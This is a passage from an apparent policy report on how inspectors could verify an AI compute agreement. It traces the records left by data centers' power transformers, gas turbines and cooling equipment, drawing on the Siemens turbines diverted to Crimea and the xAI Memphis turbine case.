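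One of the most promising uses of solid-state transformers is to convert medium-voltage power from the grid directly into the 800-volt direct current that Nvidia plans for its future racks. Golden writes that this would bypass the conventional transformer entirely, which is true inside the site. But if the power arrives on a transmission line, a conventional transformer still has to bring it down to medium voltage first. For now, solid-state units are much more likely to replace the smaller transformers near the server halls than the large one at the substation.

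Solid-state transformers could become a bigger problem for inspectors if they reach transmission voltages, because a light, standardized unit could ship without a heavy-transport permit. Golden notes that their supply chains also have bottlenecks, since China makes about 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, which some of their chips require. But gallium goes into many other products, and manufacturers can use silicon carbide instead, so tracking gallium would be a poor way to find a data center.

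New factories could also make transformers easier to get. Hitachi Energy is building a $528 million plant in Gallman, Mississippi, that will start production in 2029 (Kowalski 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). It will make what the company calls small and medium-sized units, rated from 10 to 160 MVA and up to 230 kV (Walton 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*).

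These units are small by grid standards, but a 160 MVA transformer at full capacity could carry the peak load of a site with roughly 75,000 to 85,000 H100s. Still, the plant wouldn't do much harm to verification, because inspectors would already be asking Hitachi Energy for records.

Large transformers are hard to replace at a site that takes power from a transmission line, though the main exception is a used unit. The installed stock is a worse problem for transformers than for accelerators, because a chip hidden before an agreement would fall far behind newer ones within several years, while a transformer could still be useful decades later. Inspectors would have to start with an inventory of the large transformers a country already had.

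### Who makes transformers, core steel and breakers

Far more companies make large transformers than make the key parts of AI chips, and none dominates its market as TSMC does. The larger ones include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, Mitsubishi Electric, South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung, and China's TBEA and China XD, and there are many smaller firms. The United States alone had eight manufacturers of high-voltage units in 2022, according to *How a transformer shortage threatens the grid* (Behr, 2022).

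Those American firms supply only a small part of their home market. The Climate Leadership Council estimates that imports make up about 80% of large power transformers and 50% of smaller distribution transformers. Mexico is the biggest source, with 34% of all transformer imports by value in the year to July 2026.

The supply of steel for transformer cores is more concentrated. Golden estimates that China makes 56% of the world's grain-oriented steel and the United States 12.5%. The few producers include Baowu in China, Nippon Steel in Japan, POSCO in South Korea and Cleveland-Cliffs, the only one in North America. Cleveland-Cliffs can make 240,000 tons a year, just under half of the 489,000 tons that North America uses.

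| Input | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic for AI chips | TSMC has 90% of contracts | Very high |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it | Very high |
| Grain-oriented steel | A few producers, with China at 56% of output | High |
| Large power transformers | Probably a few dozen firms, in many countries | Medium |
| High-voltage breakers | Many of the same large electrical companies | Medium |
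| Medium-voltage switchgear | Global brands and many local assemblers | Low |

Inspectors couldn't track steel precisely enough to detect the amount used in one large transformer. By Yao and Dvorkin's figures, a 200 MVA transformer contains about 206 tons of steel of all kinds, less than 0.1% of what Cleveland-Cliffs can make in a year. Scrap and measurement errors could easily hide that much. Steel can also cross a border as part of another product, which a count of steel shipments alone would miss. After the United States put a 25% tariff on imported steel in 2018, imports of electrical steel fell sharply, and Wood Mackenzie found that manufacturers were bringing in finished cores from Mexico and Canada to avoid the duty.

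Inspectors could still use steel records to tell whether a country was building many more transformers than it declared. To find a particular site, though, they would need records from the transformer makers, and there are enough makers that some could be outside an agreement. This is a disadvantage compared with accelerators in 2026, but it would matter less after chipmaking spread, because that would not increase the number of transformer makers. The transformer shortage might increase it, however. Companies have announced nearly $1.8 billion of investment in transformer production for North America since 2023, according to Wood Mackenzie.

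High-voltage breakers and large transformers have similar suppliers, including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova. Medium-voltage switchgear is much harder to track, because many local firms buy breakers from a large manufacturer and assemble the cabinets themselves. The breaker manufacturer may know only the assembler's address.

### What the records contain and where they stop

A large transformer leaves many records before anyone switches it on. They include the order, the serial number on its nameplate, and a test report with measurements of that particular unit. Customers often send an engineer to watch the tests. The manufacturer also has to arrange delivery, and may send staff to help assemble the transformer on site.

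| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and design papers | Manufacturer | Capacity, voltages and buyer | The buyer may not have chosen a site |
| Serial number and test report | Manufacturer and first owner | Which unit this is and how it performed | Later moves |
| Customs entry | Customs authorities | Type, value, countries and importer | Sales within a country |
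| Heavy-transport permit | Road authorities | Weight, date and route | Each authority knows only its own part of the route |
| Equipment register | Utility | Current location and condition | Units that other companies own |
| SF6 report | Environmental regulator | Amount of gas in high-voltage equipment | Often only a total for the whole utility |

The international customs system uses one code for every oil-filled transformer above 10 MVA, so a unit for a small factory and one for a gigawatt data center can have the same code. The United States splits this category at 100 MVA. Published trade statistics combine all the shipments under a code, so analysts can use them to estimate Mexico's share of American transformer imports but not to find out where the transformers went. Inspectors would need the individual customs entries, and even these may give the address of the importer's office instead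 of the installation site.

SF6 reports are of limited use for verification. The US Environmental Protection Agency's reporting program has collected totals for each large utility system, and a data center with a few breakers would normally fall below the reporting threshold. In 2025, the agency proposed ending most of the program. California's rules are more helpful because they require owners to keep an inventory listing each device's serial number and location. But the European Union is phasing SF6 out of new switchgear in stages between 2026 and 2032, and SF6 records will cover less of the equipment as manufacturers switch to other gases or vacuum.

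A transformer is hardest to trace at two points, the first of which is when it is ordered. Wood Mackenzie reports that the shortage is forcing developers and utilities to reserve production slots further in advance. A company with several possible projects may reserve a slot before it knows where the transformer will go. Inspectors would learn that someone wanted a large transformer, but would have to check again later to find out its location.

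A transformer can also be hard to trace after delivery to a utility or a dealer. A utility can store it as a spare, move it to another substation or sell it without having to tell the manufacturer. The utility's own register should still show where the unit is, so inspectors could continue the search if the utility cooperated. A dealer may keep only an invoice. To follow a resale across a border, inspectors would need an international register that links a transformer's serial number to its current owner and location, and none exists.

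Inspectors can trace a large transformer reliably to its first owner, but less consistently after that. Much the same is true of chips, though a transformer is far harder to move secretly. Suppose a manufacturer delivers a 200 MVA transformer to a utility, which installs it in a substation beside an industrial park. Inspectors can use the factory records to find the substation and the nameplate to confirm that it is the right transformer. To learn which building uses the power, they also need to see the utility's customer records or visit the park.

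Inspectors would also have to rule out many other buyers. In Yao and Dvorkin's baseline scenario, data centers in 2030 are short 4.7 GVA of their own transformers, which is 40.2% of what they need. That implies a total need of about 11.7 GVA, or roughly 2% of the transformer capacity the country requires that year. This figure counts small distribution transformers and leaves out the units that utilities install upstream to serve data centers, so data centers' share of large units could be quite different. Tuddenham reports that data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the equipment shortfall, but that is a share of unmet demand, not of sales.

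If 2% is roughly right for large units, an inspector who picked a delivery at random would almost always find a substation, a power plant or a factory. Most of these would be easy to rule out from documents, because a utility can show what its substation serves. The remaining deliveries might be worth a visit, but a large transformer is a much weaker sign of AI than an order for high-bandwidth memory. Switchgear is an even weaker sign, and would be most useful for confirming what a transformer record already suggests, for instance when both went to the same unexplained address.

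### If the shortage ends

Transformer shortages have already eased in parts of the market. In 2022 and 2023, utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers, the small cylinders that each serve a few houses. Orders then fell and manufacturers caught up, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. The consultancy also expects the American shortage of generator step-up transformers to narrow from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030, as new factories open and demand from renewable energy weakens. An agreement shouldn't depend on a shortage that could mostly end in a few years.

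Even in a glut, manufacturers would build at least the largest transformers to order, so their production would still leave records. These units vary because grids differ, which a glut would not change, and no manufacturer wants to store a 400-ton transformer until a matching customer appears.

The records are less dependable for units between about 10 and 100 MVA, which are large enough to supply a substantial data center. Engineers are trying to standardize transformers, which Yao and Dvorkin recommend because interchangeable units would make the grid easier to repair. If the engineers succeed, manufacturers could start keeping popular models in stock. A glut would make this more likely, since manufacturers with idle workers would have a reason to build ahead of orders. Utilities might also sell the spares they bought during the shortage.

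An agreement could deal with much of this by requiring owners to register every transformer above a certain size and report each sale or move. Governments already keep such registers for cars and aircraft, which are also made in standard models. A register would be easier to set up while most large units are still built for a named customer, and it would have to include existing transformers. Without a register, inspectors could probably rely on factory records for the largest transformers even during a glut, but they would gradually lose track of the medium-sized ones.

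## Gas turbines and other on-site generation

A data center that generates its own electricity, usually by burning natural gas, can do without a transmission line and often without a large transformer. Its builder doesn't need to ask a grid operator for a connection, so inspectors who relied on connection records would miss the site. Their chances of finding it through its power plant depend heavily on the type of plant.

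### The kinds of plant

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades. The blades turn a shaft, which drives the compressor and a generator. Heavy-duty turbines, designed for power stations, are the largest. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also boils water for a steam turbine. The most efficient of these plants convert more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

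Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines. GE Vernova's LM6000, for example, uses the core of an engine that flies on Boeing 747s and 767s. These turbines burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant, but they are light and start within minutes, and some versions come on trailers. Companies such as Solar Turbines and Kawasaki make smaller industrial turbines, mostly for factories and pipelines.

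Piston engines for power generation work much like truck engines but usually run on gas, and a site can install dozens side by side. Fuel cells produce a current from gas without burning it. In the type that data centers buy most, the fuel reacts with oxygen across a hot ceramic layer.

| Plant | Typical size of one unit (MW) | Units for 100 MW, without spares |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine | 40 to almost 600 | 1 to 3 |
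| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 60 | 2 to 4 |
| Small industrial turbine | 5 to 40 | 3 to 20 |
| Piston engine | 2 to 20 | 5 to 50 |
| Fuel cell | About 0.3 | About 300 |

A site with no grid connection needs spare generating units, because it has no other backup when one stops. Its generating capacity can therefore be well above the power its computers use.

Solar panels with batteries need no fuel but take up a lot of land. Panels in a sunny place produce 20 to 25% of their rated output on average, so supplying a constant 100 MW takes 400 to 500 MW of panels, which cover about 10 square kilometers. Carrying that load through 16 hours of darkness and weak sun takes 1,600 MWh of batteries. A cloudy week would still cause a shortfall, so most designs keep some gas generation.

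### Why blades limit the supply of turbines

In the newest heavy-duty turbines, gas reaches the first row of blades at about 1,600°C, which is hotter than the melting point of the blades' nickel alloys (roughly 1,300 to 1,400°C). The blades don't melt because cooler air flows through narrow passages inside them and out through tiny holes, and because a ceramic coating slows the heat. The stationary vanes that direct the gas onto the blades need similar protection.

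To make a blade, a foundry first molds a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling passages. Workers surround it with wax in the shape of the blade, coat the wax in more ceramic, and melt the wax out. They pour molten alloy into the gap under vacuum, then cool it slowly from one end so that the metal's crystals line up along the blade. Some blades are a single crystal. They then dissolve the core with chemicals. If the core shifted or a stray crystal formed, the foundry has to scrap the blade.

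Few companies can do this reliably. The main Western ones are Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. They also cast blades for jet engines, so power companies compete with airlines for furnaces. A new foundry can take years to win a turbine maker's approval. Turbines already in service also need replacement blades, which takes capacity away from new machines.

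An order for blades usually identifies the model of turbine they fit, but not where the turbine will run. Blade records would be most useful for estimating how many turbines a manufacturer could build, and for detecting a fleet that uses more spare blades than its declared turbines should need.

### Three large manufacturers and a growing number of others

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries account for about two-thirds of the gas turbine capacity under construction worldwide, according to Global Energy Monitor, a research group that catalogs power plants. Production of large turbines is therefore more concentrated than that of large transformers, but less concentrated than that of advanced chips.

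An inspector would also have fairly few gas turbines to track. Siemens Energy sold 194 in its 2025 fiscal year, and a small team could ask about each one.

But the shortage is bringing in competitors. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes how the shortage has added Italy's Ansaldo Energia to the field of suppliers. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility won its first American order in 2025, for two 380 MW turbines that it promised to deliver by the end of 2026.

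Chinese manufacturers spent decades building foreign designs under license and now have their own. Dongfang Electric's 50 MW turbine entered commercial service in 2023, and a 300 MW Chinese prototype was first fired in 2024. They are smaller and less efficient than the best Western turbines, and China still imports turbines. But a state hiding a data center would probably accept a higher fuel bill, so it could use a less efficient turbine. Turbine supply could therefore become less concentrated well before Chinese turbines are competitive on the world market.

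### Order books in late 2026

GE Vernova (2026) reported in October that its gas turbine orders and reservations had reached 122 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW), up from 62 GW a year earlier. It expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year. Part of the growth is in reservations, which customers make before placing a firm order.

| Manufacturer | Order book | Date | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
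| GE Vernova | 122 GW, including reservations | End of September 2026 | Taking reservations for 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | Nearly 70 GW, with another 15 GW quarter behind it | Reported August 2026 | Three years or more |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 35 GW, large turbines only | Reported August 2026 | Few openings in 2029 and 2030 |

The delivery dates for GE Vernova come from *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), and the Siemens figures come from *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy expected a larger total, 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, with reservations included. On that basis, GE Vernova has a little under half of the three companies' commitments and Siemens Energy has almost two-fifths. That leaves about 14% for Mitsubishi, but its share is probably higher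 because its figure leaves out smaller turbines.

Takao Tsukui, chief executive of Mitsubishi's American business, told Nikkei Asia in September that he expects worldwide demand for gas turbines to pass 100 GW in 2026 for the second year running. 凤凰网's *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), which relays the interview in Chinese, also reports that contract prices have risen about 20% in a year. Smaller turbines are no easier to get. Kawasaki's chairman told Nikkei that orders for its small and medium-sized models stretched about five years ahead.

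Manufacturers are expanding more cautiously than one might expect from their order books. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity, but only by its 2030 fiscal year (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could last until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

Inspectors who could read these order books would get years of warning about some projects. As with transformers, a reservation may not name a site, but S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy expects to turn reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average.

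A turbine order is also weak evidence of AI. Goldman Sachs, in a forecast cited by Nikkei, expects American data centers to need 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. Even if gas turbines supplied all of that growth, they would add up to about 17.5 GW a year, roughly a sixth of world orders. Most turbines go to ordinary power stations, which inspectors would have to rule out first.

### What developers bought when turbines sold out

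Data center developers bought aeroderivative turbines, piston engines and fuel cells rather than wait until 2030. One developer ordered turbines from a company that had not sold a turbine before. The table lists some of the larger deals announced in 2024 and 2025.

| Customer | Equipment | Announced capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Joule Capital Partners, for a campus in Utah | Caterpillar piston engines, with batteries | 4 GW |
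| Oracle, through the power company VoltaGrid | Jenbacher piston engines | 2.3 GW |
| Crusoe | 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft startup | 1.2 GW |
| Crusoe | 29 GE Vernova aeroderivative turbines | About 1 GW |
| American Electric Power, for data centers | Bloom Energy fuel cells | Up to 1 GW |

These announcements add up to about 9.5 GW. Some of the equipment may never run, but the plans show that developers regard engines and fuel cells as real alternatives at the scale of the largest AI sites. Speed is a large part of the appeal. In July 2025, Bloom Energy promised to have fuel cells powering an Oracle data center within 90 days, whereas a new heavy-duty turbine would have taken years.

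Batteries let a site run with fewer generators, but they can't replace them all. An AI training run can raise or lower its power draw by many megawatts within seconds, and batteries absorb these swings so that the generators don't have to. Solar and batteries can also run a small site on their own for much of the time. In 2025, Redwood Materials built a 12 MW system in Nevada from solar panels and old car batteries. It powers a Crusoe data center with about 2,000 AI chips, which is far too small to matter for most agreements.

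Heavy-duty turbines are therefore fairly easy to replace, so verification depends heavily on the records that their substitutes leave. Aeroderivative turbines leave records that are nearly as good, since they come from few manufacturers and need specialist maintenance. Fuel cells at this scale come mostly from one company, Bloom Energy. Piston engines are the main gap, because many companies make them, dealers sell standard models from stock, and mines, oil fields and hospitals all buy them. A 100 MW site could run on 40 engines of 2.5 MW each, and none of those sales would look unusual on its own.

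All plants that burn or react gas need a steady supply of it, which is harder to replace than any particular machine. At 40% efficiency, a 100 MW plant uses about 20 million cubic feet of gas a day. That normally requires a pipeline, since the alternative is about 25 tanker trucks of liquefied gas every day. Pipeline companies record how much gas each large customer takes. Inspectors who collected these records along with turbine records could cover most on-site generation, including piston engines, but they would need cooperation from gas companies as well as equipment makers. A site beside a gas field could still avoid using a public pipeline.

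Going without the grid is also expensive. Penrod (2026) reports in *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities* that Mitsubishi Heavy's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, expects data centers to return to utilities because of the cost. His company sells turbines to utilities, so he has an interest in saying this, but his prediction fits Epoch AI's observation that nearly all sites with their own power eventually connect to the grid. This is only mildly reassuring for verification, because a government with a secret project doesn't have to compete on cost as a company does.

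### How manufacturers follow their turbines

Unlike a large transformer, a gas turbine can't run for decades with little attention from its manufacturer. Parts in the hot section crack and wear, so operators typically open a heavy-duty turbine to inspect and replace them after about 24,000 hours, or less than three years of constant running. A more thorough overhaul follows at about 48,000 hours.

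Many owners pay the manufacturer to maintain their turbines under a service contract that can last 20 years or more. The manufacturer supplies the blades, sends engineers and keeps a history of each turbine by serial number. It often also monitors the turbine remotely. Sensors send temperatures, vibration, speed and output to a center where engineers look for early signs of failure. An inspector could use the same data to learn how many hours a turbine had run and how much power it had produced.

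This makes turbines easier to trace than transformers or chips, as long as the owner cooperates. An owner who disconnected the sensors would lose useful warnings and might breach the contract, and the missing data would give inspectors a reason to visit.

Turbine owners can depend heavily on the manufacturer for maintenance. In 2022, a turbine from the Nord Stream gas pipeline was in Montreal for an overhaul when Canada imposed sanctions on Russia, and Canada had to grant an exemption before Siemens Energy could return it. But owners of older models can often get parts and repairs elsewhere. Independent firms repair blades and sell copies of common parts, and Iran's MAPNA, which began by building turbines under license, now makes its own versions. Small turbines and piston engines are even easier to maintain without the manufacturer, since an owner can train mechanics and stock parts.

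### The Siemens turbines in Crimea

The best-known case of a diverted turbine began with a sale that looked legal. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Union banned the supply of power equipment there. Russia wanted to build two power stations in Crimea with a combined capacity of about 940 MW. In 2015, a Siemens joint venture in St. Petersburg sold four turbines to Technopromexport, a Russian state company, under a contract that gave their destination as Taman, on the Russian mainland just across the strait from Crimea.

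The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in mid-2015 that the turbines were probably meant for Crimea. Siemens denied this and said the customer had confirmed in writing that the turbines would stay on the mainland. Reuters also reported evidence in 2016 that they would go to Crimea, but Siemens still delivered them.

In early July 2017, Reuters cited people with knowledge of the delivery as saying that turbines had arrived in Crimea. Within days, a Reuters reporter saw large objects under tarpaulins at the port of Feodosia that matched the turbines in size and shape. Siemens then said it had reliable information that at least two of the four turbines were in Crimea, and later that month it confirmed that all four were. Technopromexport maintained that it had bought the turbines second-hand and had them modernized in Russia.

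Siemens's records were accurate up to delivery. They listed the buyer and the turbines' intended site, and the machines were unmistakable. But a turbine in storage sends no operating data, so remote monitoring couldn't reveal the move. Only the buyer's written promise tied the turbines to Taman. Journalists and their sources warned of the move two years in advance, but neither Siemens nor the German government acted in time.

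In response to the discovery, Siemens temporarily stopped deliveries of power equipment to Russian state-controlled customers, offered to buy the turbines back, and said its own staff would deliver and install future turbines at the agreed site. It also sued in Moscow to cancel the sale, but lost. The European Union imposed sanctions on three people and three companies.

The power stations still started up without Siemens's help, the first units in October 2018 and the rest in March 2019. The turbines were an older model that Siemens had built in Russia, and MAPNA made its own version, so the Russians had other sources of expertise. A newer design might have been harder to run. Even so, inspectors shouldn't count on a lack of spare parts to shut a plant down, at least for the first several years.

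The change Siemens made afterward would be the most useful one for an AI agreement. If the manufacturer has to install each turbine at its declared address and report when it next services the turbine, a buyer has much less opportunity to move it unnoticed. An inspector would also need the right to ask about a turbine that had been delivered but never started.

### Thermal images in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. In January 2025, it applied to the county health department for a permit to run 15 of them permanently.

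The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group that opposed the turbines, commissioned aerial photographs that March. They showed 35 turbines, whose combined capacity the group put at about 420 MW. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, replied that only 15 were running and that the company was storing the others at the site. Ordinary photographs couldn't show how many were running, because an idle turbine looks much like a running one.

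The group then had the site photographed again with a thermal camera. The exhaust of a running turbine is several hundred degrees Celsius, so it stands out against an idle unit at air temperature. At least 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat.

In July 2025, the health department approved the 15 turbines, with a capacity of 247 MW. At 175 to 205 MW for every 100,000 H100s, 247 MW could run about 120,000 to 140,000 of them, and all 35 turbines could run about 205,000 to 240,000. Neither range is an estimate of how many chips were there, because the site also had some grid power by then and needed spare turbines. But an inspector who relied on the permit would have badly underestimated how big the site could be.

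xAI and the health department said there was no violation, because temporary turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days. The US Environmental Protection Agency rejected that reading in January 2026, when it updated its rules for turbines. Whoever was right in 2025, the exemption meant that more than half of the site's turbines had left no trace in the permit files.

The Memphis case is good evidence that outsiders can check a declaration cheaply, since a small organization did it with a hired aircraft and a camera. The case is much weaker evidence about finding hidden sites, because everyone knew where Colossus was and neighbors had complained about the turbines. A thermal image also shows only how many turbines are running at one moment, not how much power they produce. Inspectors would want repeated images, preferably taken at times the operator couldn't predict.

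### Air permits and backup generators

Memphis residents knew what xAI had asked for because air permits in the United States are public. Under the Clean Air Act, a company that wants to install a large source of air pollution must first get a permit from a state or local agency. Gas turbines and diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The application normally lists each unit's model, capacity and location, and how many hours a year it may run. Agencies often publish a draft permit and invite comments before construction starts, so the record can exist before anything is visible in satellite images.

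Data centers on the grid also need these permits for their backup diesel generators. A typical unit produces 2 to 3 MW. If a permit lists 50 generators of 2.5 MW each, and the operator keeps one in five as a spare, the site needs about 100 MW. A hospital might have a few generators of this size, but very few places other than data centers have 50, so a large group of them is a much stronger sign of a data center than a gas turbine or a large transformer.

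In 2025, Business Insider used permits for backup generators to map the data center industry. Its reporters requested the permits from agencies across the country and identified 1,240 data centers that companies had built or won approval for by the end of 2024. They also used the generators' capacity to estimate how much electricity the sites could use. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, now publishes a list of the air permits it has issued to them.

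The permits have gaps. Applicants often use a subsidiary's name, as xAI did in Memphis, where CTC Property LLC filed the application. Some black out equipment details as trade secrets, and rules for smaller generators vary by state. Reporters could still find most large sites because applications have to give the site's real address and companies had little reason to hide from an environmental agency.

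A company trying to hide a site could also leave out the backup generators. A cloud provider can't let its customers' websites go down, but an AI training run saves its progress regularly and can restart after an outage, with the loss of some hours of work and perhaps some money. Backup generators are therefore useful for finding ordinary data centers and declared AI sites, but a site that only trains models doesn't need them.

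Permits for the main generators are harder to avoid legally, and other countries have similar ones. The European Union requires permits or registration for nearly all combustion plants that burn fuel at a rate of 1 MW or more, and its members must keep public registers of the medium-sized ones. These rules cover piston engines as well as turbines, so they help with equipment that sales records would miss. But a government can exempt a military site from environmental rules or not publish the permit. Inspectors would then have to rely on gas deliveries, the manufacturer's service records, and the heat of the exhaust.

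## Chillers, cooling towers and liquid cooling

A data center that runs on its own piston engines needs as much cooling as one on the grid, so a builder who avoids leaving grid records still has to install cooling equipment. Inspectors could look for this equipment in manufacturers' sales records or on the outside of the building.

### How the heat gets out

A chiller works like a refrigerator. Warm water from the server halls flows past tubes of refrigerant, which absorbs the water's heat and boils. A compressor squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the air outside, so it can release that heat and turn back into a liquid. A valve then lowers the pressure, which cools the refrigerant, and the cycle repeats. An air-cooled chiller has fans that blow the heat away, while a water-cooled chiller passes it to a second loop of water that runs to a cooling tower.

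Inside a cooling tower, a fan draws air through falling water to speed up evaporation. This works best in dry air and uses roughly 2.6 million gallons of water a year for each megawatt, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article for Nvidia (Parker, 2026). At that rate, a 100 MW site would need about 260 million gallons a year. If it bought the water from a public supplier, the supplier would have a record.

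A dry cooler is a large radiator. Fans blow outdoor air over coils carrying liquid, without refrigeration or evaporation, so the liquid stays at least a few degrees warmer than the air.

Direct liquid cooling happens inside the building. A coolant distribution unit, or CDU, pumps coolant through plates on the chips and transfers the chips' heat to the building's water. A chiller, cooling tower or dry cooler must still cool that water. Dense AI racks need liquid because air can remove only about 20 to 30 kW per rack, according to *Cooling Becomes AI's Bottleneck and How Chinese Manufacturers Are Breaking In* (Zhou, 2026). Nvidia's newest racks use more than 190 kW.

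| Outdoor equipment | Scale | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | About 1 MW up to the largest sites | Any, but they use more power in hot weather |
| Water-cooled chillers with cooling towers | Economic above 5 to 10 MW | Best in dry air, with plenty of water |
| Dry coolers alone | Any, if there is room for them | Cool places, or warmer ones if the chips accept warm coolant |

### Who makes chillers and who buys them

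Five companies (Carrier, Daikin, Johnson Controls, Trane and Vertiv) sold 74.2% of data center chillers in 2025, according to the market research firm Global Market Insights. Johnson Controls was the largest, with just under 21%. This market is more concentrated than the one for large transformers, but a builder could also use an ordinary commercial chiller. Many more companies make those, including Gree, Midea and Haier in China. Cooling towers come from specialists such as Baltimore Aircoil and Evapco, which also supply factories and power stations.

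Most of these companies' customers have nothing to do with AI. *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments* (Chauhan, 2026) reports estimates by Barclays analysts that data centers account for about 5% of Carrier's sales, 10% of Trane's and slightly more than 10% of Johnson Controls'. These percentages cover all the companies' products, so the share for large chillers alone is probably higher. Even so, an inspector reading the order books would mostly find orders from hospitals, offices and factories.

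The size of an order reveals more than the type of equipment. Global Market Insights estimates that 1 MW of computing needs about 285 tons of cooling, as much as a commercial building of 115,000 square feet. (A ton is the cooling needed to freeze a ton of water in a day, or about 3.5 kW.) A 100 MW site would therefore need as much cooling as 11.5 million square feet of offices, or about four Empire State Buildings. Any manufacturer would remember such an order. Inspectors would be much less likely to notice it if the buyer split it among several manufacturers and dealers, because a single 285-ton chiller costs only about $250,000 to install and could be for a hospital.

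Some newer chillers are easier to link to data centers. In Contracting Business' *Johnson Controls Highlights Data Center Cooling Innovations at AHR 2026*, a Johnson Controls director says the company began investing around 2020 in equipment designed for data centers, including an air-cooled chiller called the YVAM. The sale of a YVAM is better evidence of a data center than the sale of a general-purpose chiller, but it doesn't show whether the data center is for AI. A builder who wanted to avoid attention could buy the general-purpose model and accept a higher electricity bill.

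Manufacturers rarely publish lead times for chillers, but a large one generally takes months to arrive, compared with about two and a half years for a large power transformer. Converge Digest reports that makers of data center power and cooling equipment had record order backlogs in early 2026, but supply is growing quickly. Carrier is investing more than $600 million in a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, which should begin operating in 2027, according to Climate Control News' *Carrier expands US production* (2026). Chiller orders would give inspectors some warning of a new site, but less than transformer or turbine orders would.

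### Nvidia's warm-water claim

On January 5, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Las Vegas that water entering the company's upcoming Rubin systems could be as warm as 45°C, and that at that temperature "no water chillers are necessary for data centers." If he was right, data centers could stop buying chillers, one of the main cooling purchases that inspectors might track.

Shares in cooling companies fell the next day. Johnson Controls closed down 6.2% and Trane 2.5%, according to Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO’s CES Talk* (2026). Modine, a smaller cooling company, fell by as much as 21% before recovering to a loss of 7.5%.

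Coolant that enters a Rubin rack at 45°C leaves at about 55°C, and a dry cooler can bring it back down to 45°C if the outdoor air is several degrees cooler than that, as it is nearly all the time in most places. Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* quotes another Nvidia employee making the same argument earlier, at a conference in 2024.

Operators have reasons to keep chillers anyway. Alex Cordovil, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro Group, told Fierce Network that they have preferred to run chips slightly cooler to make them work faster. They also want chillers available for heat waves. His firm had already expected warmer coolant to reduce chiller sales, and he saw no reason to lower its forecast further. Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026), published a month after the speech, takes a similar view, stating in its full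 title that data centers still need them.

Nvidia's cooling director, Ali Heydari, makes a smaller claim than Huang did. He told Parker that the company's reference design might need chillers for about 1% of the year in some climates, or three to four days. The operator would still have to buy and install the chillers, and the sale would leave the same record as if they ran all year. A data center in a cool climate might have no chillers, and so no sale to record.

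Orders since then don't suggest that customers have given up on chillers. The Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026) reports that commercial heating and cooling orders at Carrier, Johnson Controls and Trane rose by 43 to 73% in the third quarter, and that Carrier's data center orders rose by about 300%. Trane Technologies' (2026) bookings across the whole company grew less, by 20%. These figures include other equipment, so chiller sales could have grown more slowly. It is also early to judge, because Nvidia started mass shipments of Rubin only in September 2026, and companies usually choose a site's cooling well before the chips arrive.

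### Coolant distribution units

Halls full of Nvidia's latest racks can't run without coolant distribution units (CDUs), and hospitals and offices have no use for them. The market research seller MarketPublishers, in *Global Coolant Distribution Unit for Data Centers Market 2026*, estimates that manufacturers sold about 88,000 CDUs in 2025, mainly to data centers, at an average of $15,000 each. Some went to scientific supercomputers, but an unexplained order for several hundred CDUs would still be a much stronger sign of AI than an unexplained order for chillers.

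Supply looks fairly concentrated for now. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market to Approach $7 Billion by 2029* (2026) names Vertiv as the leader in liquid cooling, with CoolIT, nVent and Boyd also in strong positions. Larger companies have been buying the specialists. Uptime Institute (2025) reports that Eaton bought Boyd's thermal business and Schneider Electric bought 75% of Motivair for $850 million. But Dell'Oro also reports new entrants, and Zhou describes Chinese manufacturers breaking into a high-end market that a few firms had dominated.

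However, tracking CDUs has much the same weaknesses as tracking chips. CDUs can be moved by truck, they stand indoors where satellites can't see them, and more companies are learning to make them. A CDU consists of pumps, valves, sensors and a heat exchanger. The best ones are hard to build, but a state that can make its own accelerators could probably make adequate CDUs too. If chip records failed because production had spread, CDU records would probably fail for the same reason.

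A site can also do without CDUs if its racks are less dense. An eight-chip H100 server needs about 10 kW, so a rack with two of them stays within the limit for air cooling. The building has to be larger and the fans use more electricity, but a government might accept both. CDU records could support other evidence, for instance if a large transformer and 200 CDUs went to the same address, but they couldn't replace chip records by themselves.

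### Counting fans from orbit

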